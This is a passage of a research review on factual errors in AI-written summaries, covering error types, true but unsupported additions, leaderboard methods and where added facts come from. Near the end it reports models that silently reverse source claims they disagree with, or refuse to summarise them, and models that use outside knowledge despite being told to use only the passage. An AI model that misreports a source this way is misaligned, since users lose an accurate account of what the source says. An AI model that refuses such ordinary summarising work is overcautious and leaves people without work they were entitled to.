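All three did better on wrong subjects and objects than on wrong predicates, by 10 to 15 points for intrinsic errors. QAFactEval, the best of them, ranked the unfaithful summary higher about one time in three when the error was an intrinsic predicate, and did little better than guessing on wrong references. One likely reason is that QAFactEval and Q² ask questions about the summary and compare the answers. Pagnoni and colleagues suspected that two earlier methods of this kind were trained mainly on questions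 about entities. A question such as "Who complained?" does not test whether the complaint was public.

The gap between entities and predicates may not be general. In a second task, where people could introduce any error, QAFactEval scored 65.3 on intrinsic subject and object errors and 72.3 on intrinsic predicate errors. There were only 28 pairs of the first kind and 17 of the second, so chance could explain the reversal. But people in this task also tended to write subtler errors. In one pair, changing "urged" to "discouraged" lowered the score from all twelve methods, while changing a footballer who "has signed" a contract to one who "is considering signing" it lowered the score from only eight.

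Choosing between two versions of a summary is easier than judging one alone. For intrinsic predicate errors, the BARTScore method scored the faithful version higher than the unfaithful one in 96.6% of pairs. It reached only 60.7 on the table's scale, because scores vary so much between articles that no single cut-off separates good summaries from bad. A program that picks among edited candidates could therefore use such a score, provided that one candidate is faithful. No candidate will be faithful if the error is in a verb and the candidates differ only in their names.

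Other tests also show that false links and wrong references are hard to detect. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) ran three checkers on FRANK, and all three generally did worst on these errors. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) tested a quick detector based on word statistics. The detector picked up a weak signal for entities from outside the article (64.6 on the same scale) but none for wrong references or false links. This is expected, because these errors involve ordinary words such as "because" and "she".

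### Books and research papers

News articles are short, and a reader can often refute a wrong statement with one sentence from the source. That may not be possible with a novel. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had five language models summarise 26 books published in 2023 or 2024. They split the summaries into 3,158 claims and paid people who had already read the books to check the claims.

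Of the 205 unfaithful claims classified in detail, about 39% concerned the state of a character or relationship, 32% concerned events, and 11% concerned causes and effects. In one summary, Alan Bushy, the abusive former boyfriend of a character called Lilly, becomes a suspect because the murders were so meticulous. In the book, he becomes a suspect because he abused her. Both names are right and he is a suspect, so only the reason is wrong.

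Refuting 50.2% of the 205 claims required indirect reasoning, while the book directly contradicted 36.8%. The rest were matters of opinion or required information from outside the book. Kim and colleagues conclude that checks centred on entities do not cover all the errors that language models make. Their best automatic checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, had an F1 score of only 58.2 out of 100 on unfaithful claims. F1 is high only if a checker finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

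Summaries of research papers have a different weakness. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied 4,900 summaries by ten models of abstracts and articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a result:

- It drops the quantity or the group studied, so that a finding about the participants becomes a claim about people in general.
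- It changes the past tense to the present.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

They counted how many summaries had such a broad conclusion and subtracted the number of original texts that had one. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. When LLaMA 3.3 70B was given a simple request to summarise them, 89 of its summaries had one, an excess of 69 points. Across different prompts, the excess ranged from 26 to 73 points for LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and from −1 to 20 for the Claude models. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although it reduced the excess for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11 points to 4.

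In one case, the original text reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It had the right drug, disease and age group but left out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

Not all the cases are this serious. Peters and Chin-Yee also count a change from "bariatric surgery was associated with" a lower rate of cancer to "is associated with", which many readers would accept as a fair paraphrase. The percentages therefore probably overestimate how many summaries mislead. The comparison with human writers is more convincing because it applies the same strict standard to them and the models. Expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, were not significantly broader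 than the articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models mostly generalised more than older ones, but their last tests were in March 2025. Rates for late-2026 models could be quite different.

### Whether entity errors have become less common

In FRANK's CNN/DM results, the share of faulty summaries with a wrong subject or object falls from 46–56% for the three older models to 37% for BERTSum and 25% for BART. The last two had learned from large amounts of general text before they learned to summarise. Multiplying by each model's overall error rate gives a rough idea of what changed. Between Seq2Seq and BART, wrong subjects and objects fell from about 34% of all summaries to 6%, while wrong references fell only from 11% to 8%. The remaining types became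 more prominent mainly because entity errors had become so much rarer. (The text by Pagnoni and colleagues gives the overall error rates of BERTSum and BART the other way round from their table, but this would alter the figures for BART by only about a point.)

The evidence for this trend is thin. BART's percentages all match counts out of just 24 faulty summaries, which would mean that six had a wrong subject or object. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 24 is 12% to 45%, which almost reaches the older models' shares. On XSum there is no clear fall. BERTS2S, the model with general pretraining, had a share of 25%, against 24% to 32% for the others.

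*HALoGEN* (2025) applied FRANK's error types to newer models, from 2023 and 2024. It classified 100 unsupported statements from the models that summarised best, 83% as intrinsic and 17% as extrinsic. Wrong entities were still common among the intrinsic errors, as were wrong predicates. But a detector that looks for names missing from the source would miss most of these errors, because their material came from the source.

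Errors of any kind had become rare by then. *HALoGEN* reports that about 3% of the statements in GPT-4's summaries were unsupported. But if each statement in a ten-statement summary has an independent 3% chance of being unsupported, about 26% of such summaries will contain at least one unsupported statement.

More recent evidence points towards errors of meaning and context but does not show how many of them involve names. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that 19% of short highlights generated from longer descriptions took something out of context, while 7% contradicted the description. These figures are uncertain, because experts who rechecked a sample found no error in slightly over half of the marked passages. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models.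 Human readers rated the human summaries as more faithful. A separate check against outside knowledge found the models less reliable than people, especially on claims that required reasoning or synthesis. Such a claim can still contain a wrong name or number, for instance if a model adds two figures incorrectly.

It is hard to get a longer trend by comparing these studies. FABLES has no category for wrong names, so its results don't show what share of errors involve entities, and Peters and Chin-Yee looked only for broad conclusions. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) had to merge labels into four coarse types to compare just four datasets. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) coded AI tools' answers about documents sentence by sentence and had to add categories for errors that an existing scheme did not cover.

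A proper test would have BART and a current model summarize the same articles, then have the same readers label the errors in the shuffled summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. None of these studies did that. The entity share probably fell on CNN/DM up to 2020, but we don't know how it has changed since.

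## How often do summarisers add true statements the source does not support?

Most of the error counts in the last section don't separate true statements from false ones. The workers who labelled FRANK, for example, marked material that was not in the article without having to check whether it was true. Counting true but unsupported statements requires someone to check whether each unsupported statement is true, and few researchers have done that by hand. Three studies that did found true additions in about 8% of summaries (for the best model tested in 2020), 16% of names and numbers (2021) and 9% of sentences (2025). These figures are hard to compare because each study counted something different.

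### Whole summaries in 2020

Maynez and colleagues ran the first large count. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and, for each article, collected the BBC's reference summary and one summary from each of four models. Three of the models were trained only on XSum. The fourth, BERTS2S, started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text.

In the first round, three trained annotators read each summary beside its article and marked any words that the article did not support. A summary counted as unfaithful if all three marked the same word. The second round covered 1,869 machine summaries with unsupported material. The annotators judged each summary true or false as a whole, and could use Wikipedia and Google Search as well as the article. They needed evidence for everything in a summary to judge it true, and it counted as true only if all three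 agreed.

| Summariser | Faithful | Unfaithful but true | Unfaithful and not judged true | True share of the unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 24.7% | 2.6% | 72.7% | 3% |
| TConvS2S | 21.5% | 5.4% | 73.1% | 7% |
| TranS2S | 20.7% | 4.6% | 74.7% | 6% |
| BERTS2S | 26.9% | 7.8% | 65.3% | 11% |
| BBC reference summaries | 23.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

BERTS2S wrote 39 summaries that were unfaithful but true, and the pointer-generator, which can copy words from the article, wrote 13. The 95% confidence intervals for their rates are 5.8–10.5% and 1.5–4.4%, so the difference is probably real. Maynez and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT's general training, which gave the model background knowledge.

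Maynez and colleagues also conclude that over 90% of extrinsic errors were false. That is right for the four models together (about 94%) but slightly too high for BERTS2S. Of its 500 summaries, 64.1% had an extrinsic error, and 6.6% had an extrinsic error but were true. So 10.3% (6.6 / 64.1) of the summaries with extrinsic errors were true, and 89.7% were false. They quote the 6.6%, which is a share of all 500 summaries, as a share of the errors.

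A few of the true summaries had intrinsic errors, so a statement can be true but unsupported even if it adds no new material. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" is correct, but makes the connection from their own knowledge.

Unsupported material appeared in 76.9% of the reference summaries, slightly more than the 73.1% for BERTS2S. Maynez and colleagues left the reference summaries out of the second round because they presumed that the BBC's journalists were accurate. If the journalists were, they wrote true but unsupported summaries almost ten times as often as the best model. The models had learned to add details about as often as the journalists did, but the details were usually wrong.

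The share of summaries counted as faithful depends heavily on the rule that a summary is unfaithful only if all three annotators mark the same word. All three did so in about 1,530 of the 2,000 machine summaries, but 1,869 went into the second round. The other 340 or so presumably had a mark from just one or two annotators. If one annotator's mark were enough, fewer than 7% of the machine summaries would count as faithful.

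### Names and numbers in 2021

Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately. Two of them and three graduate students labelled 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries of randomly chosen XSum articles. They first checked whether the article supported the entity in its context. If it did not, they searched for the fact online.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
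| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not judged true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9% |

In one summary, BART placed an event in Cardiff. The article did not give the location, but the annotators confirmed it online. In another, BART called a café "Waverley", a name that was not in the article and was wrong. In an intrinsic error, a summary placed a power station in Swansea, which the article mentioned only as a man's home town.

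BART added 862 entities from outside the source articles, and 51% of them were true. If the intrinsic errors also count as false additions, the true share falls to 48%. Twenty such summaries would contain about eleven true but unsupported names or numbers, and nearly as many false ones from outside the articles.

The annotators agreed well. On a sample of 800 entities, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.81, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

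### Why one study found nine in ten wrong and the other half right

A good part of the gap comes from whether a study judges whole summaries or single entities. The type of article does not explain it, because both studies used XSum. Maynez and colleagues count a summary with one correct addition and one wrong one as false, so the correct addition is not recorded. In one of their examples, a model correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016 but named the candidate "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Their method marks the whole summary as false, although a count by entity would include the year as a true addition.

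The entity counts allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. BART's summaries had about 3.5 entities each. Suppose that every summary had exactly that many, and that each entity was supported, true or false independently of the others. Then:

- The chance that all the entities are supported is 0.677^3.5, or about 26%.
- The chance that none of them is false is 0.832^3.5, or about 53%.
- The difference, 27%, is the share of summaries with at least one true addition and no false entity.

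Under these assumptions, 74% of summaries would have an unsupported entity, and 36% of those (27 / 74) would contain nothing false. Judging whole summaries would therefore lower the true share from about half to about a third for the same model output.

That still leaves a large gap to 11%. Some of it must come from errors outside names and numbers, which Cao and colleagues did not count. The annotators for Maynez and colleagues marked any unsupported words, and in the BERTS2S summaries the marked passages averaged about six words. A six-word claim can be wrong in more ways than a name can. When Cao and colleagues reused these annotations, they also noticed that the annotators had often marked an entire summary if it missed the point of the article.

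BART was probably better than BERTS2S at guessing correctly, since it was the newer and stronger summariser. Among the four older models, the one with general training had the highest true share (11%, against 3% to 7% for the others), so a further rise with a better model would be unsurprising. Cao and colleagues traced much of the information BART added back to XSum's training articles, so the articles a model learns to summarise from matter too.

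Maynez and colleagues required three votes for "true", which lowers the count whenever one annotator dissents. A majority vote would probably have raised the figures by only a few points, because the annotators rarely disagreed about truth (kappa was 0.88 to 0.91).

Neither study counted a fact as true if nobody could verify it, so both undercount true additions. The undercount is probably larger for whole summaries, because a single detail missing from the web, such as a witness's name in a local news story, prevents the entire summary from being counted as true.

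The same annotators could easily find out how much each factor contributes by labelling BART and BERTS2S summaries of the same articles, first entity by entity and then as wholes. Without that comparison, "over 90% wrong" and "half right" are best read as measuring different things. An editor deciding whether to publish a summary unchecked needs the first figure, while the second is more useful for deciding what to do about a particular name that a program has flagged.

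### Sentences that need outside knowledge

Both counts are out of date, since few people would choose BERTS2S or BART to summarise a document today. A more recent dataset by Ding and colleagues, VeriGray (2025), contains 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. They took the documents and some of the summaries from an earlier benchmark, FaithBench, and generated the other summaries with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

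VeriGray labels every sentence s by its relation to the source document D and outside knowledge E. In the definitions below, ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ¬s means s is false, and D ∪ E means the document and outside knowledge together.

| Label | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | 61% |
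| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not Explicitly-Supported | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | 9% |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | 12% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | different readings lead to different labels | under 1% |
| No-Fact | s states nothing that needs checking | the rest |

In this scheme, Fabricated and Contradicting sentences count as unfaithful, and together they make up 15% of the total. Ding and colleagues put Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences in a separate group called "Not Sure", because reasonable annotators might disagree about them.

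Out-Dependent is the closest label to "true but unsupported". In one example, an article about golf reports that Jack Nicklaus had six green jackets by 1986, and the summary credits him with six victories in the Masters Tournament. That is true, but a reader has to know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. In another, an article describes the current year as the 46th of the Booker Prize without giving the date, and the summary refers to the 2014 shortlist.

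By contrast, a sentence about another golfer, Camilo Villegas, is Fabricated. According to the summary, he tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. The record was actually for the total scored by all the players that day, which was five.

The Out-Dependent share is only an approximate measure of true additions. It could be too high, because some of these sentences need so little outside knowledge that many people would call them faithful. For example, the FaithBench annotators had all accepted the sentence about the Booker Prize. It could also be too low, because a sentence with one true addition and one invented detail counts as Fabricated, as does a true sentence if the annotators cannot find evidence for it.

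In GPT-5's summaries, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% fell into the two Not Sure classes. Ding and colleagues do not split the 16% in their text, but most of it is presumably Out-Dependent, since Ambiguous sentences were rare overall. If so, true additions would outnumber unfaithful statements by more than two to one, the reverse of what Maynez and colleagues found for BERTS2S. DeepSeek-V3 also had 16% in the Not Sure classes. Qwen3-8B had by far the most unfaithful sentences, at 32%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from FaithBench, had the fewest, at 3%.

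The two newer large models therefore still relied on outside knowledge for many sentences, despite the prompt's instruction to stick to the passage. GPT-5 did so even though it invented relatively little.

The longer a summary is, the more likely it is to contain at least one such sentence. VeriGray's summaries average five sentences. If each sentence has an independent 16% chance of falling into a Not Sure class, a five-sentence summary has a 58% chance (1 − 0.84⁵) of containing at least one. If each has a 6% chance of being unfaithful, the chance of at least one unfaithful sentence is 27%. Independence is a fair assumption because Ding and colleagues found only a weak connection between one sentence being unfaithful and the next being unfaithful.

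VeriGray has several limits:

- Two graduate students did all the labelling. They reviewed each other's work and had to cite a web page for each Out-Dependent sentence, but two people with similar training may share the same idea of what "everyone knows".
- Five language models looked for possible labelling errors, but only among sentences that were not already Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. This check could add sentences to those classes but could not remove any, so it may have inflated them slightly.
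- The documents come from older public datasets. Many describe well-known events from years ago, which a model may have read about in training. It would have less to add, and would probably be wrong more often, when summarising an internal company report.
- Only three of the models were new in 2025, and one of those was small.

The rate for GPT-5 is therefore a rough guide to how one model handled one set of mostly familiar documents. It is still better evidence about recent summarisers than any XSum result.

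### What the leaderboards count

Newer models have many published scores, but the two best-known tests do not separate true additions from false ones. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which each model summarises the same private set of articles. A classifier called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

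Vectara relaunched the leaderboard in late 2025 with over 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, some much longer and more technical than before. Vectara prompts each model to use only the passage, and not to infer or use its internal knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) lists March 2026 rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

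Vectara's test measures whether a summary is consistent with the article, although Vectara describes hallucination as generating "factually incorrect information". If HHEM works as intended, a summary that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris fails just like one that places it in Lyon when the article mentions neither city. A 10% hallucination rate could therefore come entirely from false statements, entirely from correct background information, or from any mixture.

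The rate also depends on the articles and the judge. On the old version of the leaderboard, which Ecosyste.ms copied in August 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8%. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports 12.5% for the same model, measured by a language-model judge given human annotations as examples. This fifteenfold difference is far larger than the gaps between most models on either list.

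Google's FACTS Grounding test contains 1,719 requests to summarise, rewrite or answer questions about a document, each with an instruction to use only that document (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Language-model judges fail an entire response if they find a single unsupported claim in it. They also fail responses that do not properly address the request, since a model could otherwise score well by writing something supported but empty, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3".

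One of the judge prompts sorts sentences into "supported", "unsupported", "contradictory" and those that need no support. The "unsupported" label covers both true and false additions. In the prompt's example, the text is about the colours of apples and bananas, and the response claims that bananas are cheaper than apples. The correct label is "unsupported", although the claim is true in most supermarkets.

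*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reported results with newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 74.2% of requests, GPT-5 on 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro on 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 62.1%. In March 2026, a newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, put GPT-5.2 in the lead with 76.2%, which means that even the leading model failed on almost a quarter of requests.

The judges probably make these results look worse than human readers would. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and the counts here are calculated from the published precision and recall. People found 68 of the responses ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75, of which people agreed with only 33, and GPT-5 flagged 115, of which people agreed with only 46. Some of the extra flags may be harmless background knowledge that the human raters let pass, but we can't tell from the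 totals.

Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the answers that appear above search results. One in nine claims lacked support in the sources the answer cited, though an unsupported claim could still be true. This is a rate per claim, so it is not comparable with Vectara's rate per summary.

In their 2026 comparison of human and machine summaries, Liu and colleagues object to scoring summaries only against their source. They argue that people more often add outside material deliberately, to give context, while models more often make it up. Source-only scoring penalises both, so it puts human writers at a disadvantage. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average on their own check against outside knowledge, but that check cannot detect true but unsupported additions, because it passes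 any true claim.

Counting true additions requires checking the same claims against both the source and outside evidence, as Maynez and colleagues did in 2020 and Ding and colleagues did in 2025. Vectara and Google already do the first check. They could look up a sample of the claims that failed it and publish the share that turned out to be true.

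## Where do the added facts come from?

Three things could explain why BART expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". XSum's reference summaries often contain names and titles that are missing from the articles, so training on them rewards adding them. BART had also learned from a lot of general text, some of it presumably about Juncker. Or it may just have filled a familiar pattern with the most likely words, which happened to be right.

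The best evidence suggests that summarisers from around 2021 learned to add details by training on reference summaries, which probably also supplied many of the details. Models that summarise on request can draw on much more general knowledge, and they sometimes use it even when the source contradicts it.

### How reference summaries reward guessing

*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains the habit of adding facts with a short BBC article about a football transfer. In the article, a 29-year-old Scot named Graham, previously at Hibs (Hibernian), has signed a two-year contract with "the Gloucestershire outfit". The reference summary adds that his first name is Brian, that he is a striker and that the transfer was free. BART, trained on XSum, wrote that League Two side Cheltenham Town had signed "Hibernian midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the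 season".

The first name, the position and the loan are wrong. The club and its division are right, but neither is in the article. The sentence therefore mixes true and false additions, and readers can't tell from the wording which are which.

Guesses like these pay off in training. In a sample of 43 XSum summaries of player signings, all gave the player's full name, 88% gave the position and 78% gave the length of the contract, often without support from the article. King and colleagues describe the effect on a single detail, such as the position. Let F be the position that a summary gives, or "none" if it gives no position. They assume for simplicity that a summary with a more probable detail is itself more probable. A summariser that looks for the most probable summary will then write the value f with the highest

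P(F = f | source).

It leaves the position out only if "none" is more probable than any single position.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "midfielder" a probability of 35%, "defender" 25%, "striker" 20%, "goalkeeper" 8% and "none" 12%. It will write "midfielder". If these probabilities are accurate, and the players without a stated position have the same mix of positions, about 40% of the players are midfielders (35 / 88), so about 40% of the guesses are true but unsupported and the rest are false.

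If summarisers work like this, common details should be even more common in their output than in the reference summaries. King and colleagues found this for football positions and for word sequences in general. Training on XSum teaches a model to guess, because about 18% of the words in a small sample of its reference summaries had no support in the article, compared with 2% for CNN/DM.

When an XSum article calls someone "Mr" or "Ms" and the reference summary mentions the same person, the summary always gives a first name, so BART always adds one. Whether the added name is correct depends on how many first names are plausible. BART gets "Juncker" right because "Jean-Claude" is a safe guess, but it gets "Graham" wrong because hundreds of first names could come before it.

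When BART adds the correct first name "Antonio" to a summary, it might have learned that Antonio Conte coaches the Italian football team, or only that "Antonio" usually comes before "Conte". King and colleagues report that their experiments with this name strongly suggest the second explanation. They also gave BART nine versions of a three-sentence report about a fire, with made-up places and different types of building. All nine summaries included an unsupported location, and eight mentioned arrests or people in hospital. BART can't have remembered these fires, because they never happened, but the details it added are typical of BBC reports about fires.

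(XSum's training and validation data also contain 44 reference summaries with the stray sentence "All pictures are copyrighted", and BART wrote it for four test articles.)

This analysis shows that the output resembles the training data. King and colleagues then built a method that blocks words that are probably guesses as the model writes. They did not retrain BART on reference summaries without the unsupported details, which would have tested more directly whether the training data causes the model to add facts.

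### Tracing true additions back to XSum

BART may also have learned the facts themselves from XSum. To investigate this, Cao and colleagues trained two models to restore a name or number missing from a reference summary, given the article and the rest of the summary. Both models started from BART, but one was then trained on XSum and the other on CNN/DM. Cao and colleagues ran both on the entities they had labelled by hand in BART's summaries.

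The two models gave similar probabilities to entities that the article supported. Many true additions, however, had a high probability under the XSum model and a very low one under the CNN/DM model. The log-ratio measures this difference for an entity e:

σ(e) = log (P_XSum(e) / P_CNN/DM(e))

Each P is a model's probability for e, given the article and the rest of the summary. The log-ratio is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive when the XSum model's is higher. With natural logarithms, a value of 5 means the XSum model's probability is about 148 times the other model's.

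For each true addition, Cao and colleagues then retrieved the ten most similar documents from each training set and counted how often the added entity appeared in them.

| Log-ratio of the true addition | Average appearances in similar XSum documents | Average appearances in similar CNN/DM documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2.19 | 0.77 |
| 0 or less | 2.85 | 2.46 |

Entities about which the XSum model was far more confident appeared nearly three times as often in the XSum documents as in the CNN/DM ones. This fits the idea that BART learned these facts from XSum.

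The low probabilities under the CNN/DM model have another possible explanation. CNN/DM's reference summaries contain little unsupported material, so a model trained on them learns to fill blanks from the article. It might give "Jean-Claude" a low probability even if BART's general training had already taught it the name. The document counts make this less likely to be the full explanation, but they are still correlations. Retraining on XSum without the relevant articles would show whether the additions disappear.

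*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) comes closer to explaining why a summariser produces a particular word. It compares the summariser's normal next-word prediction with those of two models that do not see the article. One is the general language model before it learned to summarise, and the other is a summariser.

- If the general model makes the same prediction but the summariser without the article does not, the word probably comes from general training. Some examples from CNN/DM suggested that the general model had memorised certain articles together with their summaries.
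- If the summariser without the article comes closer to the normal prediction than the general model does, the word probably comes from the summarisation data. The word pairs in these cases were much more common in XSum's training data than in CNN/DM's.

### Facts that go out of date

In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) separated what models remembered from what they read by using news too recent to be in their training data. They collected BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 about politicians and offices that had changed since 2019.

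A 2020 BBC article quotes "the prime minister" on a coronavirus lockdown and mentions Boris Johnson. PEGASUS, trained on XSum, wrote that "Prime Minister David Cameron" had defended the government's response. Cameron was prime minister for most of the period XSum covers. If the article had been from 2012 and had mentioned only "the prime minister", adding Cameron's name would have been correct.

Another PEGASUS model, trained on CNN/DM, called Joe Biden vice president in its summaries of one article from 2015 and another from 2021. The 2015 article gives him that title, so the first summary is faithful, but the 2021 article calls him president. The model may not have taken his title from the article in either case. A test on old news would count the first summary as a success.

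Cheang and colleagues tested whether general training was responsible by comparing PEGASUS with a plain Transformer, a model of similar design trained only on the summarisation data. On the recent BBC articles, 39.8% of PEGASUS's summaries and 33.3% of the Transformer's contained outdated information. On the CNN articles, the figures were 3.9% and 4.7%.

This comparison is weak evidence for Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that general training encourages outdated additions. The BBC percentages match 43 and 36 summaries out of 108, and 108 is apparently the number of summaries on which both annotators agreed. Chance could easily explain a difference of seven. The Transformer's result is more informative because that model had no general training, so it can only have learned its outdated facts from XSum.

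The tenfold difference between BBC and CNN also suggests that the summarisation data matter more than general training, although the articles differ too. General training still clearly helped, since 24.1% of PEGASUS's BBC summaries contained statements that nobody could verify, compared with 67.6% of the Transformer's.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) tested what happens when a supplied text contradicts a model's memory. Contrary to what one might hope, the model was less likely to change its answer about a regularly changing fact, such as who holds an office, than about one that never changes.

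### Nationalities guessed from names

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) changed only the person's name in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies. For example, they replaced the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name with Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described a former athlete from France who had won several French titles, but BART's summary included the claim that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

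They repeated this with 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. Separately, they tested how well BART, before it learned to summarise, could complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of ..." with the right country.

| Region of the inserted name | Summaries that gave the nationality suggested by the name | Accuracy at naming the country from the name alone |
|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 2.8% | 14.3% |
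| Europe | 13.1% | 54.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 71.2% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 35.3% |

*AdvSumm* (2025) describes a training method that significantly reduced such errors with Asian nationalities compared with ordinary BART, although errors rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

Swapping the name gives much better evidence of cause than a resemblance between output and training data. Nothing else in the biography changed, so the new name must have caused the new nationality. Memorized facts about particular people probably don't explain the effect, because names from outside Wikipedia produced a similar pattern, with rates of 26% for China and 32% for Vietnam but only 4% for Germany and 2% for France.

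The evidence that the associations come from general training is partly correlational. Across the 15 countries in the dataset, the more accurately BART could link a country's names to that country before learning to summarise, the more often its summaries got the nationality wrong (a rank correlation of about 0.8). Ladhak and colleagues also trained BART on CNN/DM and on *New York Times* summaries instead of XSum. The errors became much rarer, but the same countries remained the worst affected. So the associations seem to come from general training, while the summarisation data seem to determine how often they appear in summaries.

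The guess is always wrong in this experiment because the biography gives another nationality, but in ordinary news it would often be right. The real Naoki Tsukahara is a Japanese sprinter, so if a race report omitted his nationality, a summary that called him Japanese would add a true fact.

### What prompted models can write from memory

General language models store so much about famous works that they can summarise some of them without the text. *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) compared summaries written from full film scripts with summaries written from only the title and year. On a version of ROUGE, GPT-4o scored 41.9 with the title and year and 38.9 with the script. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.4 and 13.7 respectively.

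Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for plot summaries of 25 classic books. The models worked either from memory or from the full text, with an instruction not to use prior knowledge. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. Summaries from the full text won on average, but Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* were more complete when it worked from memory. (Some of its full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* stopped before the end.)

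These experiments show that a model's memory can supply most of a summary, but not how much it supplies when the model also has the text, because a detail found in both its memory and the text could have come from either.

### When the source contradicts the model's memory

Changing a fact in the source can show whether a model inferred an added fact from the source or recalled it from memory. One of the VeriGray summaries credited Jack Nicklaus with six Masters victories, based on an article that mentioned his six green jackets. If the article were changed to say seven jackets, a model that combined it with knowledge of golf would write "seven victories", while one that relied on its memory of Nicklaus would still write "six".

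Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, ran a large experiment of this kind with 940 pairs of invented research reports. The two reports in a pair are identical except for their central claim. In one pair, a study concludes that the Earth orbits the Sun, or that the Sun orbits the Earth. Zahraei and colleagues asked 22 models, some of them different training stages of the same model, to summarise each report in one sentence. They measured

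gap = faithful summaries of reports the model agrees with (%) − faithful summaries of reports it disagrees with (%).

A model that always followed the source would have a gap of zero. Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

Some of the failures replaced the false claim with a true one, for instance by reporting that the study had confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. The claim about the Earth is true but unsupported, while the statement about what the study confirmed is false. Other failures added no facts, such as weakening "confirmed" to "claims" or refusing to write a summary. On reports with false or prejudiced claims about health, science and social groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. Tulu-3 70B, at one stage of its training, reversed it 46.9% of the time.

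The gap therefore does not measure how often models add facts. Only 52 of the pairs concern plain facts, and another 196 concern mathematics. When Zahraei and colleagues asked questions about the reports instead of requesting summaries, the average gap among 19 open-weight models was 9.5 points for facts and mathematics and 30.6 for the health, science and social topics. The gap was close to zero for contested questions, where a model has no confident answer of its own.

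They also changed the training data, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing finished models. Removing safety-related examples made a model's summaries more faithful on the health, science and social topics, by 7.5 points after the last training stage. The summaries became slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics. Safety training therefore explains part of the overall gap, but apparently not the part involving ordinary facts.

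Other experiments find that memory interferes with reading. In *Task Matters* (2025), models did worse when a text contradicted what they had learned, even if the task was to rely on the text alone. Tasks that required no knowledge were the exception. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on reasoning tasks about documents in which real names had been replaced with fictitious ones. The replacement lowered the accuracy of recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of their success with the real names must have depended on familiarity.

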